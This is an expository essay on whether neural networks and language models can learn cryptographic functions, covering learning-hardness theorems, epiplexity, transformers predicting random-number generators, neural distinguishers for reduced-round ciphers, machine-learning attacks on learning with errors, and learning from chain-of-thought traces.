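Such a proof would typically turn each logical formula z into a source of labelled examples, so that a small circuit explains the labels exactly when z is satisfiable. Anyone with a good learner could then test satisfiability by running the learner and checking its predictions. But the source is an efficient program that uses z and some random bits r to produce an example (x, y). If one-way functions do not exist, an algorithm can take a new x, find random bits that would have produced it, and use them to compute a label. This predicts the labels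 well enough to replace the learner, so the proof would give a method for solving satisfiability without one.

The backward step works only for typical formulae, so the method solves satisfiability on average, not in every case. Even so, the proof would also have established that one-way functions exist if NP problems are hard on average. Researchers have tried to show this for decades, and it would rule out Pessiland. Applebaum and colleagues prove this consequence for proofs that query the learner in a constant number of rounds, with later queries depending on earlier answers. For simpler proofs, including those that fix all their queries in advance, they show that the polynomial hierarchy (a series of increasingly hard classes of problems that starts with P and NP) would collapse, which complexity theorists consider implausible. Proofs with an unlimited number of rounds remain possible.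 The implication that such proofs aim to establish may also be true, and is trivially true if one-way functions exist.

A later result by Hirahara and Nanashima supports the same conclusion. They show that if NP problems are easy on average, an efficient analogue of inductive inference, predicting a sequence from its past, is feasible. NP problems could be easy on average and still have hard instances, in which case the NP-hardness results about learning would all be true and efficient prediction would still be possible. A theorem that rules out learning in the typical case therefore has to assume hardness in the typical case, and the established source of that assumption is cryptography, where secret keys are chosen at random.

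## What models learn from pseudorandom data

Some of the text that language models train on contains the output of cryptographic functions. For example, a web page may list hashes next to the passwords that produced them, or large numbers next to their prime factors. During training, a language model predicts each token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Its loss on a token is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability it gave to that token. If a hash comes before its password, a model that could invert the hash would have almost no loss on the password, but this doesn't show that training can produce such a model.

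### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued against the common claim that a model trained to imitate human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. Suppose someone multiplies two large primes and writes down the product followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that sees the product must factor it to predict the primes. Similarly, if a text gives a hash followed by its plaintext, the message that was hashed, the model must recover the message from the hash. Predicting a text well can therefore require abilities its writer never had, and a model's loss can keep falling after the model passes human level.

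*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a milder example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A murder mystery names the criminal near the end. A model that predicts the name must have worked it out from the evidence, but the novelist could choose the murderer first and then plant the clues.

Critics replied that we can learn little about real models from the lowest conceivable loss, because feasible models may never come near it. One critic imagined a game of rock, paper, scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA. Perfect play would require breaking RSA, but a player who trains on the game will win a third of the time and learn nothing about RSA. Another critic pointed out that some people try to predict lottery numbers, and that we can infer nothing about their abilities from this goal. A learner with limited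 resources does best to use them where they reduce its errors most.

Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the idea that models can't exceed human ability, and his argument against that idea is sound. But it doesn't follow that training will find every ability that would lower the loss. For hashes, we can estimate how far training would get.

### Passwords and the cost of trying everything

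How hard it is to invert a hash depends on the entropy of the input, which for a uniformly random choice is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. A keyboard has 95 printable symbols, so there are 95⁶, or about 7 × 10¹¹, six-character passwords, and a random one has 39.4 bits of entropy. At a billion guesses per second, an attacker can hash every candidate and compare it with the target in about twelve minutes. A random 256-bit input has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, and trying them all at a billion billion guesses per second would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years.

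Both cases use the same hash function, but its one-wayness is assumed only for long random inputs, so it doesn't protect a short password. Premise 4 in the argument from theorem to capability is that the learner has less computing power than an attack requires. This is false for the password and true for the 256-bit input, at least for attacks by trial and error.

A network that has to predict the password directly is worse off than the attacker with twelve minutes. A model with a trillion parameters performs about two trillion operations per token, and SHA-256 takes roughly two thousand operations on a short message. If the network used every operation to test candidates, it could test about a billion in one pass and would find the password about once in 700 attempts. Averaged over all passwords, this would lower its 39.4-bit loss by less than 0.06 bits.

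Even this small gain comes only once the network implements SHA-256 exactly, since a nearly correct hash function identifies no passwords. Until then, the model can do little better than predict each character at its usual frequency, though it will probably memorise the hashes of a few very common passwords, which appear online many times. So training on such pages would almost certainly not teach a network to crack passwords by prediction. But if the same model can run code, it can write a short program that tries every candidate, because it has learned about hash functions and loops from other training data.

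### Data that look random to a bounded learner

Classical information theory cannot express this difference. Once the hash of a six-character password is known, the password contains almost no further information in Shannon's sense, because almost certainly no other six-character password produces that hash. Shannon's measure is defined for an observer with unlimited time to find the password. Finzi and colleagues define two quantities for an observer with limited computing power.

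Let X be a random dataset of n bits and T(n) a limit on running time. Consider all programs P that can, within this limit, both compute the probability of any given string and draw samples from the same distribution. Let |P| be the length of the program in bits, and let P* be the program that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using P's probabilities, so the sum is the length of a complete description of the data, including the model. The epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the best model, P*, and measures how much structure the observer can extract. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], measures the part of the data that remains unpredictable.

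A string of fair coin tosses has high time-bounded entropy but hardly any epiplexity, because a very short program that treats all strings as equally likely predicts it as well as any longer program could. An alternating string 010101… has little of either, because a short program predicts it completely. A dataset has high epiplexity only if a long program predicts it so much better than shorter ones that the improvement outweighs the added length.

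Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a cryptographic generator belongs with the coin tosses. Let G stretch a random seed of k bits into n bits, and let ε be the largest advantage that any efficient algorithm has in telling its output from random bits. For observers limited to polynomial time, the theorem gives

n − 2 − nε < H(G) ≤ n + c and S(G) ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. Nearly all n bits therefore look like noise to a bounded observer, in line with Fortnow's theorem on the best efficient model of such data. The bound on epiplexity adds that a model trained on this output has almost nothing to carry over to other tasks.

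The exact definition requires a search over all programs, which is impossible in practice, so Finzi and colleagues estimate the two quantities by training neural networks. Their simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and its final level. This area is zero for random data, because the loss never falls, and small for very simple data, because the loss falls at once. The researchers call this estimate heuristic and also use a slower, more rigorous one.

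In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on elementary cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, in which a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for setting that value. Under rule 30, for example, the new value is the left neighbour XOR (the cell OR the right neighbour), where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The models were trained to predict, from a random row of 64 cells, the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 produces periodic patterns, and the loss quickly reached its optimum. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide, and the loss kept falling slowly as computing power increased, so the estimated epiplexity was high. With rule 30, the loss did not improve at all.

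No learning-hardness theorem predicts the failure on rule 30, since the rule is fixed and contains no secret key. The models fail because the computation is too long. When Finzi and colleagues shortened the computation to eight steps, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned to predict the final row from the first as well as is theoretically possible.

The model had more trouble with the reverse task, predicting the starting row from the row eight steps later, and its loss stayed well above the optimum. Researchers believe that rule 30 is hard to invert, although cryptographers don't use it as a one-way function. The data for the two tasks contain the same pairs of rows and differ only in which row comes first, just as a page can list a password before or after its hash.

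The total Shannon entropy of X and Y is the same in either order, since H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y), but Finzi and colleagues prove that the total time-bounded entropy depends on the order. If X is random and Y = f(X) for a one-way permutation f (a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same output), then learning Y first and X second takes more bits in total than learning X first and Y second, and the difference grows faster than log n.

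Putting data in an order that is harder to predict can also teach a model more, if the data has structure to find. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games from Lichess, placing the final board position either before or after the moves. With the board first, the model had to infer moves that could have led to that position. This order produced both higher loss and higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, the board-first model solved chess puzzles about as well as the other model and was markedly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

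In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and trained models to predict the result with h bits of the starting row hidden, varying h. The best possible loss is h bits, because the hidden part has 2^h equally likely values. The models reached this loss when h was small, but the computing power required grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network tried every possible value and eliminated those that conflicted with the output seen so far.

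This experiment supports both sides of the argument about prediction. The program that generated the data never searches, so the network learned a procedure more complicated than the program itself. But it could do this only when the search fit within its computing budget, a case that premise 4 excludes.

### Transformers that predict random-number generators

Most random numbers in scientific software come from statistical generators, whose designers aim for speed and for output with no visible patterns. The simplest is the linear congruential generator (LCG), which updates a hidden state s by the rule

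s_i = a·s_{i−1} + c mod m.

With m = 16, a = 5 and c = 3, the linear congruential generator x → (ax + c) mod m starts at 0, produces 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6, 1, and goes through all sixteen values before repeating. The last binary digit of these numbers alternates, and the one before it repeats every four steps. Whenever m is a power of two and the generator goes through all m values, the k-th binary digit from the right has period 2^k. Permuted congruential generators (PCGs) disguise these short cycles. The version that NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, uses by default XORs the two halves of the state, which leaves half as many bits, and rotates the result by an amount that the top bits of the state determine.

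Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, tested whether a transformer can learn to predict the outputs of pseudorandom number generators. Each training sequence came from a generator with its own multiplier a and increment c, and the model had to predict every output from the earlier ones. The main dataset for a 16-bit state (m = 2¹⁶) had about a million sequences of 513 8-bit outputs. The test sequences used values of a and c absent from training, so the model had to infer each new sequence's parameters from its earlier outputs.

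A four-layer network predicted the next output almost perfectly after seeing 128 outputs of a new pseudorandom sequence, where guessing would be right once in 256 attempts. A single model trained on several types of generator exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on each after seeing 512 outputs.

For an LCG with a 16-bit state, Tao and Barkeshli also tried showing the model only the highest bit of each state. It still predicted the next bit with 95 per cent accuracy by the 256th position. There are 2¹⁴ valid multipliers, 2¹⁵ valid increments and 2¹⁶ starting states, so the hidden parameters amount to 45 bits. Truncation makes the information in the sequence harder to use, but 256 one-bit outputs still contain more than enough to determine those parameters.

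The number of outputs needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew as ½√m: 128 for a 16-bit state, 512 for a 20-bit state and 1,024 for a 22-bit state, the largest tested. For plain LCGs, examined in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), the requirement grows only as the fourth root of m. If the ½√m trend continued up to NumPy's 128-bit state, a model would need to see about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs to predict the next one, which is a longer sequence than any transformer can read.

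Yet NumPy's generator is not secure. Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack from 2020 by Bouillaguet, Martinez and Sauvage that recovers the 128-bit state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 hours of processor time. The attacker must know the multiplier and the permutation, whereas the transformers had to discover the structure for themselves. But in NumPy both are public. What the scaling law measures is therefore the cost of one way of learning, and someone who understands the algebra can do vastly better. (The same may hold for a language-model agent that devises attacks.)

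The sizes in the experiment were also small by cryptographic standards. Tao and Barkeshli estimate that a brute-force search over all parameters takes about 3.75·m^2.5 operations. For m = 2²², that is around 10¹⁷, which a single graphics processor could do in hours. The transformer's computation per sequence grew much more slowly, roughly as √m over the range they tested, so it had learned a more efficient method than brute force. But premise 4 was false at every size in the study.

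### How training can fail on a learnable generator

Tao and Barkeshli's training method stopped working at m = 2²⁰. After 75,000 training steps on data from the 20-bit generator alone, the loss had barely changed and the model predicted the 640th output with 4 per cent accuracy. A researcher who saw only this run might have concluded that the generator was too hard for a network of that size.

The same network reached 97 per cent when Tao and Barkeshli started it from a model already trained on an 18-bit generator and mixed in some of the 18-bit data. The 18-bit data made up 1 per cent of the sequences at first and was phased out over the first 50,000 steps. Starting from the 20-bit model, they then reached 93 per cent on a 22-bit generator. Most of the benefit came from the pretrained starting point. Part of what carried over was the network's way of representing outputs by the arrangement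 of zeros in their binary form, ignoring rotations. This representation stays useful when the state gets larger.

The easier data contained no information about the parameters of the test sequences. Premise 3, that the choice of training inputs does not depend on the key, therefore still held, yet the extra data helped. The failure at 2²⁰ reflected the difficulty of training within a fixed budget. A network's failure to learn a rule is thus weak evidence that the rule is unlearnable, unless a theorem or a long record of failed attacks supports the same conclusion.

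### Statistical and cryptographic generators

A statistical generator only has to pass a fixed list of tests, such as whether ones and zeros are equally common and whether successive outputs are uncorrelated. A cryptographic generator must pass every test that runs in polynomial time, including tests nobody has invented yet. Yao proved in 1982 that a generator meets this standard exactly when no efficient algorithm can predict its next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. A transformer that predicts a PCG's output is such an algorithm, so its success shows that PCGs of this size do not meet the cryptographic standard.

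BigCrush is one of the most demanding collections of statistical tests. According to figures that Tao and Barkeshli cite, PCGs pass it with a 49-bit state, while plain LCGs need 88 bits. A 49-bit state has fewer than 10¹⁵ possible values, far too few to resist a search, so a generator can pass BigCrush without being cryptographically secure.

A large state doesn't guarantee that a generator is hard to predict either. The Mersenne Twister, for many years the standard generator in scientific software, has 19,937 bits of state, many times more than any cipher key in common use. But every output bit is a parity of certain state bits, so Gaussian elimination can recover the state from 624 outputs of 32 bits each, just as it recovers the secret of a noiseless parity function. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) gives another reason not to rely heavily on statistical tests,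 because a generator built from a transformer passed most of the tests in a collection from NIST, the US standards agency.

Some software uses cipher-like generators. Finzi and colleagues note that JAX, Google's machine learning library, produces its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a block cipher, with the random seed as the key. A block cipher scrambles blocks of a fixed length, and cryptographers treat a good one as pseudorandom. Tao and Barkeshli leave to future work whether transformers can make progress on cryptographically secure generators.

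### Ciphers with fewer rounds

A block cipher repeats a simple step, called a round, many times, so researchers can change the difficulty gradually by varying the number of rounds. Speck32/64 encrypts 32-bit blocks with a 64-bit key in 22 rounds. Each round rotates the two halves of the block, adds one half to the other, and mixes in part of the key with XOR. After one or two rounds, the output still shows obvious traces of the input.

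In 2019, Gohr trained neural networks to detect such traces. The networks had to distinguish encrypted pairs of messages that differed in one chosen bit from encrypted pairs of unrelated messages. If the cipher behaved like a random function, they could do no better than chance. Gerault's *AI VS Cryptanalysts* reports that Gohr's networks achieved just over 90 per cent accuracy for five rounds of encryption, 79 per cent for six, 62 per cent for seven and 51.4 per cent for eight.

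The advantage over a coin toss thus shrinks faster with each added round. By the eighth it is 1.4 percentage points, which is still enough to show that eight-round Speck is not pseudorandom. An attacker with ten thousand pairs, all of the same type, could usually tell which type they were. Gohr also used his networks in an attack that recovered the key of eleven-round Speck in about 2³⁸ steps, fewer than any earlier attack on that version. The attack guesses key bits for the last rounds, decrypts with them, and checks whether the network then detects the pattern.

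Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues report in *Survey* that 238 publications had cited Gohr's paper by February 2025, and that 71 of them concerned neural distinguishers. A later paper, *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026), reduces every weight in Gohr's network to −1, 0 or 1 so that simple logic can replace multiplication. The number of rounds attacked has grown much more slowly. Attacks that combine neural and classical methods have reached 13 rounds, one more than practical classical attacks, and 14 if the attacker can also obtain encryptions under keys related to the secret one. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) finds no demonstrated case of a neural network succeeding against a properly designed cipher with all its rounds.

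Other cryptographers studied Gohr's networks and found that the networks relied largely on how differences between the messages spread through the last few rounds. The cryptographers then built a distinguisher by hand, with no neural network, that was almost as accurate. The networks had learned a real pattern before experts found it, but classical methods could also exploit it, and additional rounds destroy the pattern, so neither approach can use it.

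A secure cipher can still leak information if people use it badly. The same 2026 review describes experiments that used neural networks to estimate how much a ciphertext reveals about its message. The networks found no usable signal for AES in suitable modes of operation, but they did find one in its simplest mode, which always encrypts identical blocks identically. This leak is not evidence against the cipher itself, because the theorem for pseudorandom functions does not imply that repeated inputs are hidden.

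### Learning with errors

The most sustained attempt to attack a cryptographic assumption by training networks concerns learning with errors (LWE). Many cryptosystems designed to resist quantum computers depend on this problem. The secret is a list s of n whole numbers. Each example contains a random list a and the value

b = a·s + e mod q,

where a·s is the sum of the products of corresponding entries and e is a small random error. For instance, take q = 17, s = (1, 0, 1, 0) and a = (5, 11, 14, 2). Then a·s is 19, which is 2 mod 17, and an error of +1 gives b = 3. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would find s. LWE is therefore a close relative of noisy parity, with arithmetic modulo a larger number.

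Wenger, Chen and Lauter (2022), in *SALSA*, trained a transformer to predict b from a for a single secret s whose entries were all 0 or 1. An attacker can recover s once the network predicts slightly better than chance. Adding q/2 to the first entry of a shifts b by half the modulus if the first entry of s is 1 and leaves b unchanged if it is 0. The attacker can therefore make this change in many examples, see whether the network's predictions shift, and repeat the test for each position.

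Wenger and colleagues suggested that the attack might scale to real systems, but their own successes were modest. The method required millions of examples, and the secrets were extremely sparse. As Alfarano, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ML Attacks on LWE with Data Repetition and Stepwise Regression*, point out, exhaustive search could have found all of them. With three ones among 128 positions, there are only 341,376 candidates. (*NoMod* (2025) puts the limit at four ones, which still leaves fewer than eleven million.)

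Later versions first apply lattice reduction to the examples, a classical technique that combines them so that most entries of a become small. This helps because networks have trouble when the sum a·s wraps around the modulus several times. The reduced positions contribute little to the sum, and an attacker can fairly easily recover the secret's bits there, which researchers call the "cool" bits. The bits at the remaining positions are the "cruel" bits, and until recently networks failed if more than three of them were ones. *TAPAS* (2025), a collection of LWE datasets for AI research, tested existing attacks on secrets with three or four cruel bits equal to one.

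Alfarano and colleagues raised the limit to eight by using more data and showing the network each example several times. The table gives the largest number of ones in the binary secrets they recovered.

| Length of secret (n) | Size of modulus q | Earlier neural attacks | Alfarano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 12 bits | 8 | 14 |
| 256 | 20 bits | 33 | 70 |
| 512 | 28 bits | none reported | 12 |
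| 512 | 41 bits | 63 | 75 |

A larger modulus makes this problem easier, unlike with congruential generators, because lattice reduction works better. The increase from 12 to 75 ones in dimension 512 comes mainly from the larger modulus. Lattice reduction also takes most of the computation. Alfarano and colleagues used about 42 million processor-hours to prepare their data, while each network trained for around five days on one graphics processor. The combined attack is far better than naive search, which would need about 10²² attempts to find 14 ones among 256 positions. A method that uses the same reduction but replaces the network with a systematic search over the cruel bits had reached 12 ones in that setting and 60 in the easiest setting.

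The network's own contribution is easier to judge in experiments without lattice reduction. In dimension 64, with noise, Alfarano and colleagues recovered secrets with four ones from four million examples, each shown four times. For secrets with six ones, they needed 50 million examples, each shown twenty times, or a billion presentations. An exhaustive search of the secrets with six ones would have tested only 75 million candidates.

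Sparse secrets speed up homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, but standard encryption does not need them. The middle-strength version of ML-KEM, the lattice-based scheme that NIST standardised in 2024, uses a 12-bit modulus, 3,329, and a secret with 768 entries, about 480 of which are typically non-zero. With a modulus of that size, the neural attack has so far recovered secrets with up to 14 non-zero entries out of 256.

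## Training data that show the intermediate steps

The networks used to attack learning with errors were trained only on inputs and outputs. Premise 2 in the argument from theorem to capability is that all training data take this form, which is often false for language models. Their training text contains proofs, derivations and worked solutions. Developers also train them on traces, the written-out steps between a question and its answer, which come from people or from stronger models. Trace supervision, which includes these steps, can make a rule learnable that is not learnable from end-to-end supervision, which includes only questions and final answers.

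### One lesson per gate

Valiant concluded in 1984 that if ciphers make many concepts too hard to learn directly, teachers must build them up in steps from simple ones. A good teacher would have to "identify, name, and sequence these intermediate concepts in the manner of a programmer". Learning theory would then show how large each step can be.

Valiant defined learning as acquiring a program by any means except explicit programming. In his formal model, teachers can't choose the sequence of examples, because a teacher with just two different examples could use them as the 0 and 1 of a code and dictate the whole program. Training on intermediate steps lies somewhere between learning and programming, and Valiant thought that many ordinary ways of learning do too.

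In 1988, Rivest and Sloan proved that a learner can acquire any function that a Boolean circuit computes if a teacher gives one lesson for each gate. Each lesson provides random inputs labeled with that gate's output, and the learner may use the gates from earlier lessons as building blocks. Each gate is a simple function of things the learner can already compute, so every lesson is easy, and the whole course takes polynomial time in the size of the circuit. The resulting program never gives a wrong answer, though on rare inputs it may answer "I don't know". The theorem covers pseudorandom functions, which no efficient algorithm can learn from final outputs alone.

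### Parity with running totals

Parity is a good test case because gradient descent does badly on it without traces. With ten secret positions among 100, gradient descent needs on the order of ten trillion examples. Now suppose each example also lists, after every position, the parity of the secret bits so far.

For example, if the second, third and fifth of six positions are secret and the input is 1 1 0 1 1 0, the running totals are 0 1 1 1 0 0, and the last one is the answer. The total changes at the second and fifth positions, so both must be secret. It stays the same at the first and fourth positions even though their bits are 1, so neither is secret. Whether the third and sixth positions are secret can't be determined from this example, because their bits are 0 and would leave the total unchanged either way.

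Any example whose bit i is 1 therefore shows whether position i is secret. After m random examples, position i is still undetermined only if bit i was 0 in all of them, which has probability 2⁻ᵐ. With 100 positions and 14 examples, the expected number of undetermined positions is 100/2¹⁴, or about 0.006. Gaussian elimination, which works without traces, needs about 100 examples.

Traces also remove the obstacle to gradient descent. Predicting one running total is still a parity problem, but only over one or two earlier bits, because the new total is either the old total or the old total XOR the current bit. With up to 199 earlier bits to choose from, there are about 20,000 possible rules instead of 1.7 × 10¹³. The bound on the part of the gradient that depends on the secret then rises from one part in four million to about one in 140, and a batch of some tens of thousands of examples can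 be enough to detect a signal of that size. In 2024, Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer, which can learn parity in a single gradient update when the training data include the intermediate parities.

Intermediate steps make an even bigger difference when the data are noisy, since researchers believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn noisy parity end to end. Suppose there are 1,000 positions and each running total is independently wrong with probability 5 per cent. A learner that checks whether the total changed at position i gets the wrong answer when exactly one of the two neighbouring totals is wrong, which happens 9.5 per cent of the time. The learner can correct for this by taking a majority vote over the examples whose bit i is 1. With 100 examples in total, the chance that the vote is wrong at any of the 1,000 positions is below one in ten million.

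### One rule applied many times

A language model writes its traces one token at a time and uses the same parameters for every token. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) based a formal model of learning on this fact in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*. In their model, a rule f takes a string of tokens and returns the next token. Each step applies f to the current string, which starts as the input x, and appends the token that f returns. After T steps, the new tokens are the trace, and the last one is the answer, f_T(x).

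The learner knows a family of rules but not which member f is in use. The family is end-to-end learnable if a learner can PAC-learn the map from x to f_T(x) given pairs (x, f_T(x)). It is trace learnable if a learner can predict f_T(x) equally well from examples that contain all T tokens. In both cases, the learner is tested on new inputs without traces and judged only on its final answer.

Joshi and colleagues apply these definitions to linear threshold rules, which are about the simplest rules one could choose. The tokens are bits, and the next bit is 1 exactly when

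w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_d z_d + b ≥ 0,

where z₁ to z_d are the last d bits of the string. The weights w and the number b are the unknown parameters. This is a single artificial neuron that reads its own earlier outputs.

Such a rule is easy to learn from traces because each step gives one inequality on the weights and b. For example, with d = 3, if the last three bits are 1, 0, 1 and the next bit is 0, then w₁ + w₃ + b must be negative. A thousand traces of 500 steps each give half a million inequalities. Linear programming can find in polynomial time weights that satisfy all of them, and with enough traces these weights also give the right answer on most new inputs.

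Without traces, the learner cannot write the inequalities down, because the second one involves the first bit of the trace, the third involves the first two, and so on, and all of these bits are hidden. For a trace of 100 steps, the hidden bits in each example have 2⁹⁹ possible values, or about 6 × 10²⁹. This shows only that one method fails, but Joshi and colleagues prove that every efficient method fails if breaking RSA or factoring is hard. They show that repeatedly applying one threshold rule can imitate any threshold circuit of constant depth. An efficient learner for such rules could therefore also learn these circuits, and Kearns and Valiant had shown that no efficient learner can do so under the same assumption.

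End-to-end examples again contain enough information to learn from. There are at most 2^O(d²) different threshold rules on d bits, so a number of examples proportional to d² is enough to determine a good answer. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) analyzes a learner that receives one question at a time and must answer before it sees the solution. For threshold rules, the lowest achievable worst-case number of mistakes is proportional to d² whether or not the solutions include traces. So in this setting traces save computation but don't reduce the information that the learner needs.

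For some other families of rules, traces also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* that if a family has a finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how many different labellings its rules can produce), the number of traced examples needed does not depend on T, the number of steps in the computation. A computation of ten thousand steps thus needs no more traced examples than one of ten steps. When the learner sees only inputs and final answers, the number of examples needed can grow with T at almost any rate up to linear.

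This is surprising, since a longer trace has more steps where an error can occur. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, deal with this problem by fitting several rules to random resamples of the traces and taking a majority vote on every token. Different rules tend to err at different steps, so the majority is usually right at all of them. For traces of 1,000 steps and a failure probability of 1 per cent, 18 rules are enough. With binary tokens, no method can learn from substantially fewer examples than this one needs.

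All these results require that single steps be easy to learn. Joshi and colleagues show how to turn an efficient method for finding a rule that fits given steps into an efficient method for learning from traces. But a trace does not make a step that is hard to learn any easier, which is the limit on step size that Valiant had in mind.

### What a single neuron can learn

Malach showed in 2023 that simple threshold rules can carry out general computations one gate at a time, but he allowed a different rule at each step, whereas a language model uses the same rule throughout. Joshi and colleagues used a single rule, but they needed up to about s^L steps to imitate a circuit with s gates and depth L. With a hundred gates, that is ten thousand steps at depth 2 and 10²⁰ at depth 10.

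Magen, Joshi and Vardi (2026), in *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, reduced the number to the order of s², whatever the depth. This is difficult because the neuron must use the same list of weights at every step. Suppose the neuron computes gate i at step t_i and gate j at a later step t_j. By then the value of gate i is t_j − t_i places back in the string, so the weight for that distance must equal the strength of the connection from gate i to gate j. If it computes the gates at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, the connections from the first gate to the second and from the second to the third both have distance 1, so the neuron cannot give them different strengths.

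Magen and colleagues avoid such clashes by spacing the gates so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. For example, gates at steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 work because the six pairs are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 steps apart. Such a set is called a Sidon set. In 1941, Erdős and Turán showed how to construct Sidon sets of s numbers whose largest member is at most a constant times s². The input bits also need suitable spacing, and the neuron outputs zeros in the steps between gates.

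Circuits of polynomial size can carry out any polynomial-time computation, so a single neuron that takes its own output as input can too. Linear programming can find the neuron's weights from complete traces, so every polynomial-time computation can be learned efficiently from complete traces in the right format.

End-to-end training, which shows only inputs and final outputs, gives the opposite result. A pseudorandom function can be computed in polynomial time, so for every key there is a neuron that computes the function with that key. An efficient end-to-end learner for such neurons would learn pseudorandom functions, which is impossible if one-way functions exist. The earlier proof needed stronger assumptions, such as the hardness of RSA, because it covered only circuits of constant depth.

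Magen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a convolutional network with four hidden layers on 45,000 photographs, and it classified 72.15 per cent of new ones correctly. They then recorded the values of all its internal units on 4,000 inputs as traces, and trained a single neuron to continue the traces without access to the network's weights. After about five minutes of training on one graphics processor, the neuron agreed with the network on 99.5 per cent of test photographs and had practically the same accuracy.

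The neuron in this experiment performs a simple operation, but it is large because its list of weights has to encode all the connections of the network it imitates. The traces were also far more complete than anything in ordinary text. A mathematician who writes "it is easy to see that" leaves out steps, and the learner has to solve a small end-to-end problem to fill each gap.

### Whether language models can compute MD5

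The single-neuron result shows that computing the hash function MD5 forwards, from input to hash, can in principle be taught, although sceptics sometimes claim that language models are fundamentally unable to simulate such functions. No learning-hardness theorem applies to MD5, because it is a public function with no secret key.

*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* makes the related claim that language models fail to decrypt modern ciphers because of a "fundamental architectural constraint", and cites a proof that transformers cannot compose functions over large domains. But no published method breaks these ciphers when people use them properly, so the failure isn't evidence about any particular architecture. A limit on how many functions a network can compose in one pass also does not apply to a model that writes down each intermediate value and reads it back.

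The single neuron would be a poor way to compute MD5 in practice. MD5 takes roughly 50,000 logic gates for a short message, and the neuron would need the square of that number of steps, or 2.5 billion. A language model can work with whole 32-bit words. MD5 consists of 64 steps with about six word operations each, mostly additions, so a full trace has about 400 results and some 3,000 hexadecimal digits. Current models can easily write text of this length. Accuracy is the harder requirement, because one wrong digit makes everything after it wrong. A model that gets each operation right 99 per cent of the time will produce the correct hash only about 2 per cent of the time. At 99.99 per cent, it will succeed 96 per cent of the time.

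Testing whether models compute hashes is difficult because they memorise some of them. A model that gives the right MD5 hash of "hello" may have memorised it. The MD5 hash of an empty string, for example, appears in error messages and program code. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) compared the loss of BLOOM-176B, an openly available language model with 176 billion parameters, on hashes from its training data with its loss on random strings. The study could reliably detect memorisation of hashes that occurred more than about 90 times.

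*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) takes this into account in a test of when models need outside tools. In the easy questions, models must give the hashes of well-known short strings. The hard questions use altered hash functions with unusual constants, whose outputs no model can have seen. *Think Fast* (2026) likewise tests models on 1,500 computations with eight newly written hash functions, and some of these computations feed each output into the next function. Models have to answer in a single pass, without written steps, so the test measures how much serial computation fits into one pass. Failing it would not be evidence that a model would also fail when allowed to write out its work.

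Multiplication is the best guide to what such failures mean, because it is also a public function with many dependent steps. According to the University of Chicago's *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, researchers trained models with two to twelve layers to multiply two four-digit numbers, and with standard training all of them stayed below 1 per cent accuracy. The article says that a model with no way to store and retrieve intermediate results remains stuck, however long it trains and however large it is.

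The same research suggests that the training signal was the problem. *Why can't powerful LLMs learn multiplication?*, a companion article, reports that the researchers took the two-layer model that had failed and added a term to its training objective that rewarded it for tracking the multiplication's running sums internally. Its accuracy rose to 99 per cent, although it still wrote out no steps. (Another model succeeded after training by "implicit chain of thought", in which the written steps are gradually removed from the training examples.) The network could already represent multiplication, but end-to-end training had not found the solution. The running sums helped much as running totals do for parity.

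A language model that has never computed MD5 correctly may therefore lack suitable training examples that show the intermediate steps, the accuracy to carry out those steps, or enough room to write them down, none of which is a fundamental limit.

### Correct traces that do not help

The theorems about learning from traces assume that one rule produced all of them, but real collections mix many styles. MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems with solutions, combines 13 subsets, and similar questions may come with an explanation in words or with a program. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) proved that learning can be as hard with traces as without them when the traces come from several rules, or "thinkers", that always reach the same correct answers by different steps.

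Their first theorem holds even with only two thinkers. Each example is labeled with the thinker who wrote its trace, and the choice of thinker depends on the input. The rules to be learned are again linear thresholds on d bits, and the length of the traces can grow only slightly faster than log d. If certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, no efficient algorithm can learn to predict the answers with any fixed accuracy above one half.

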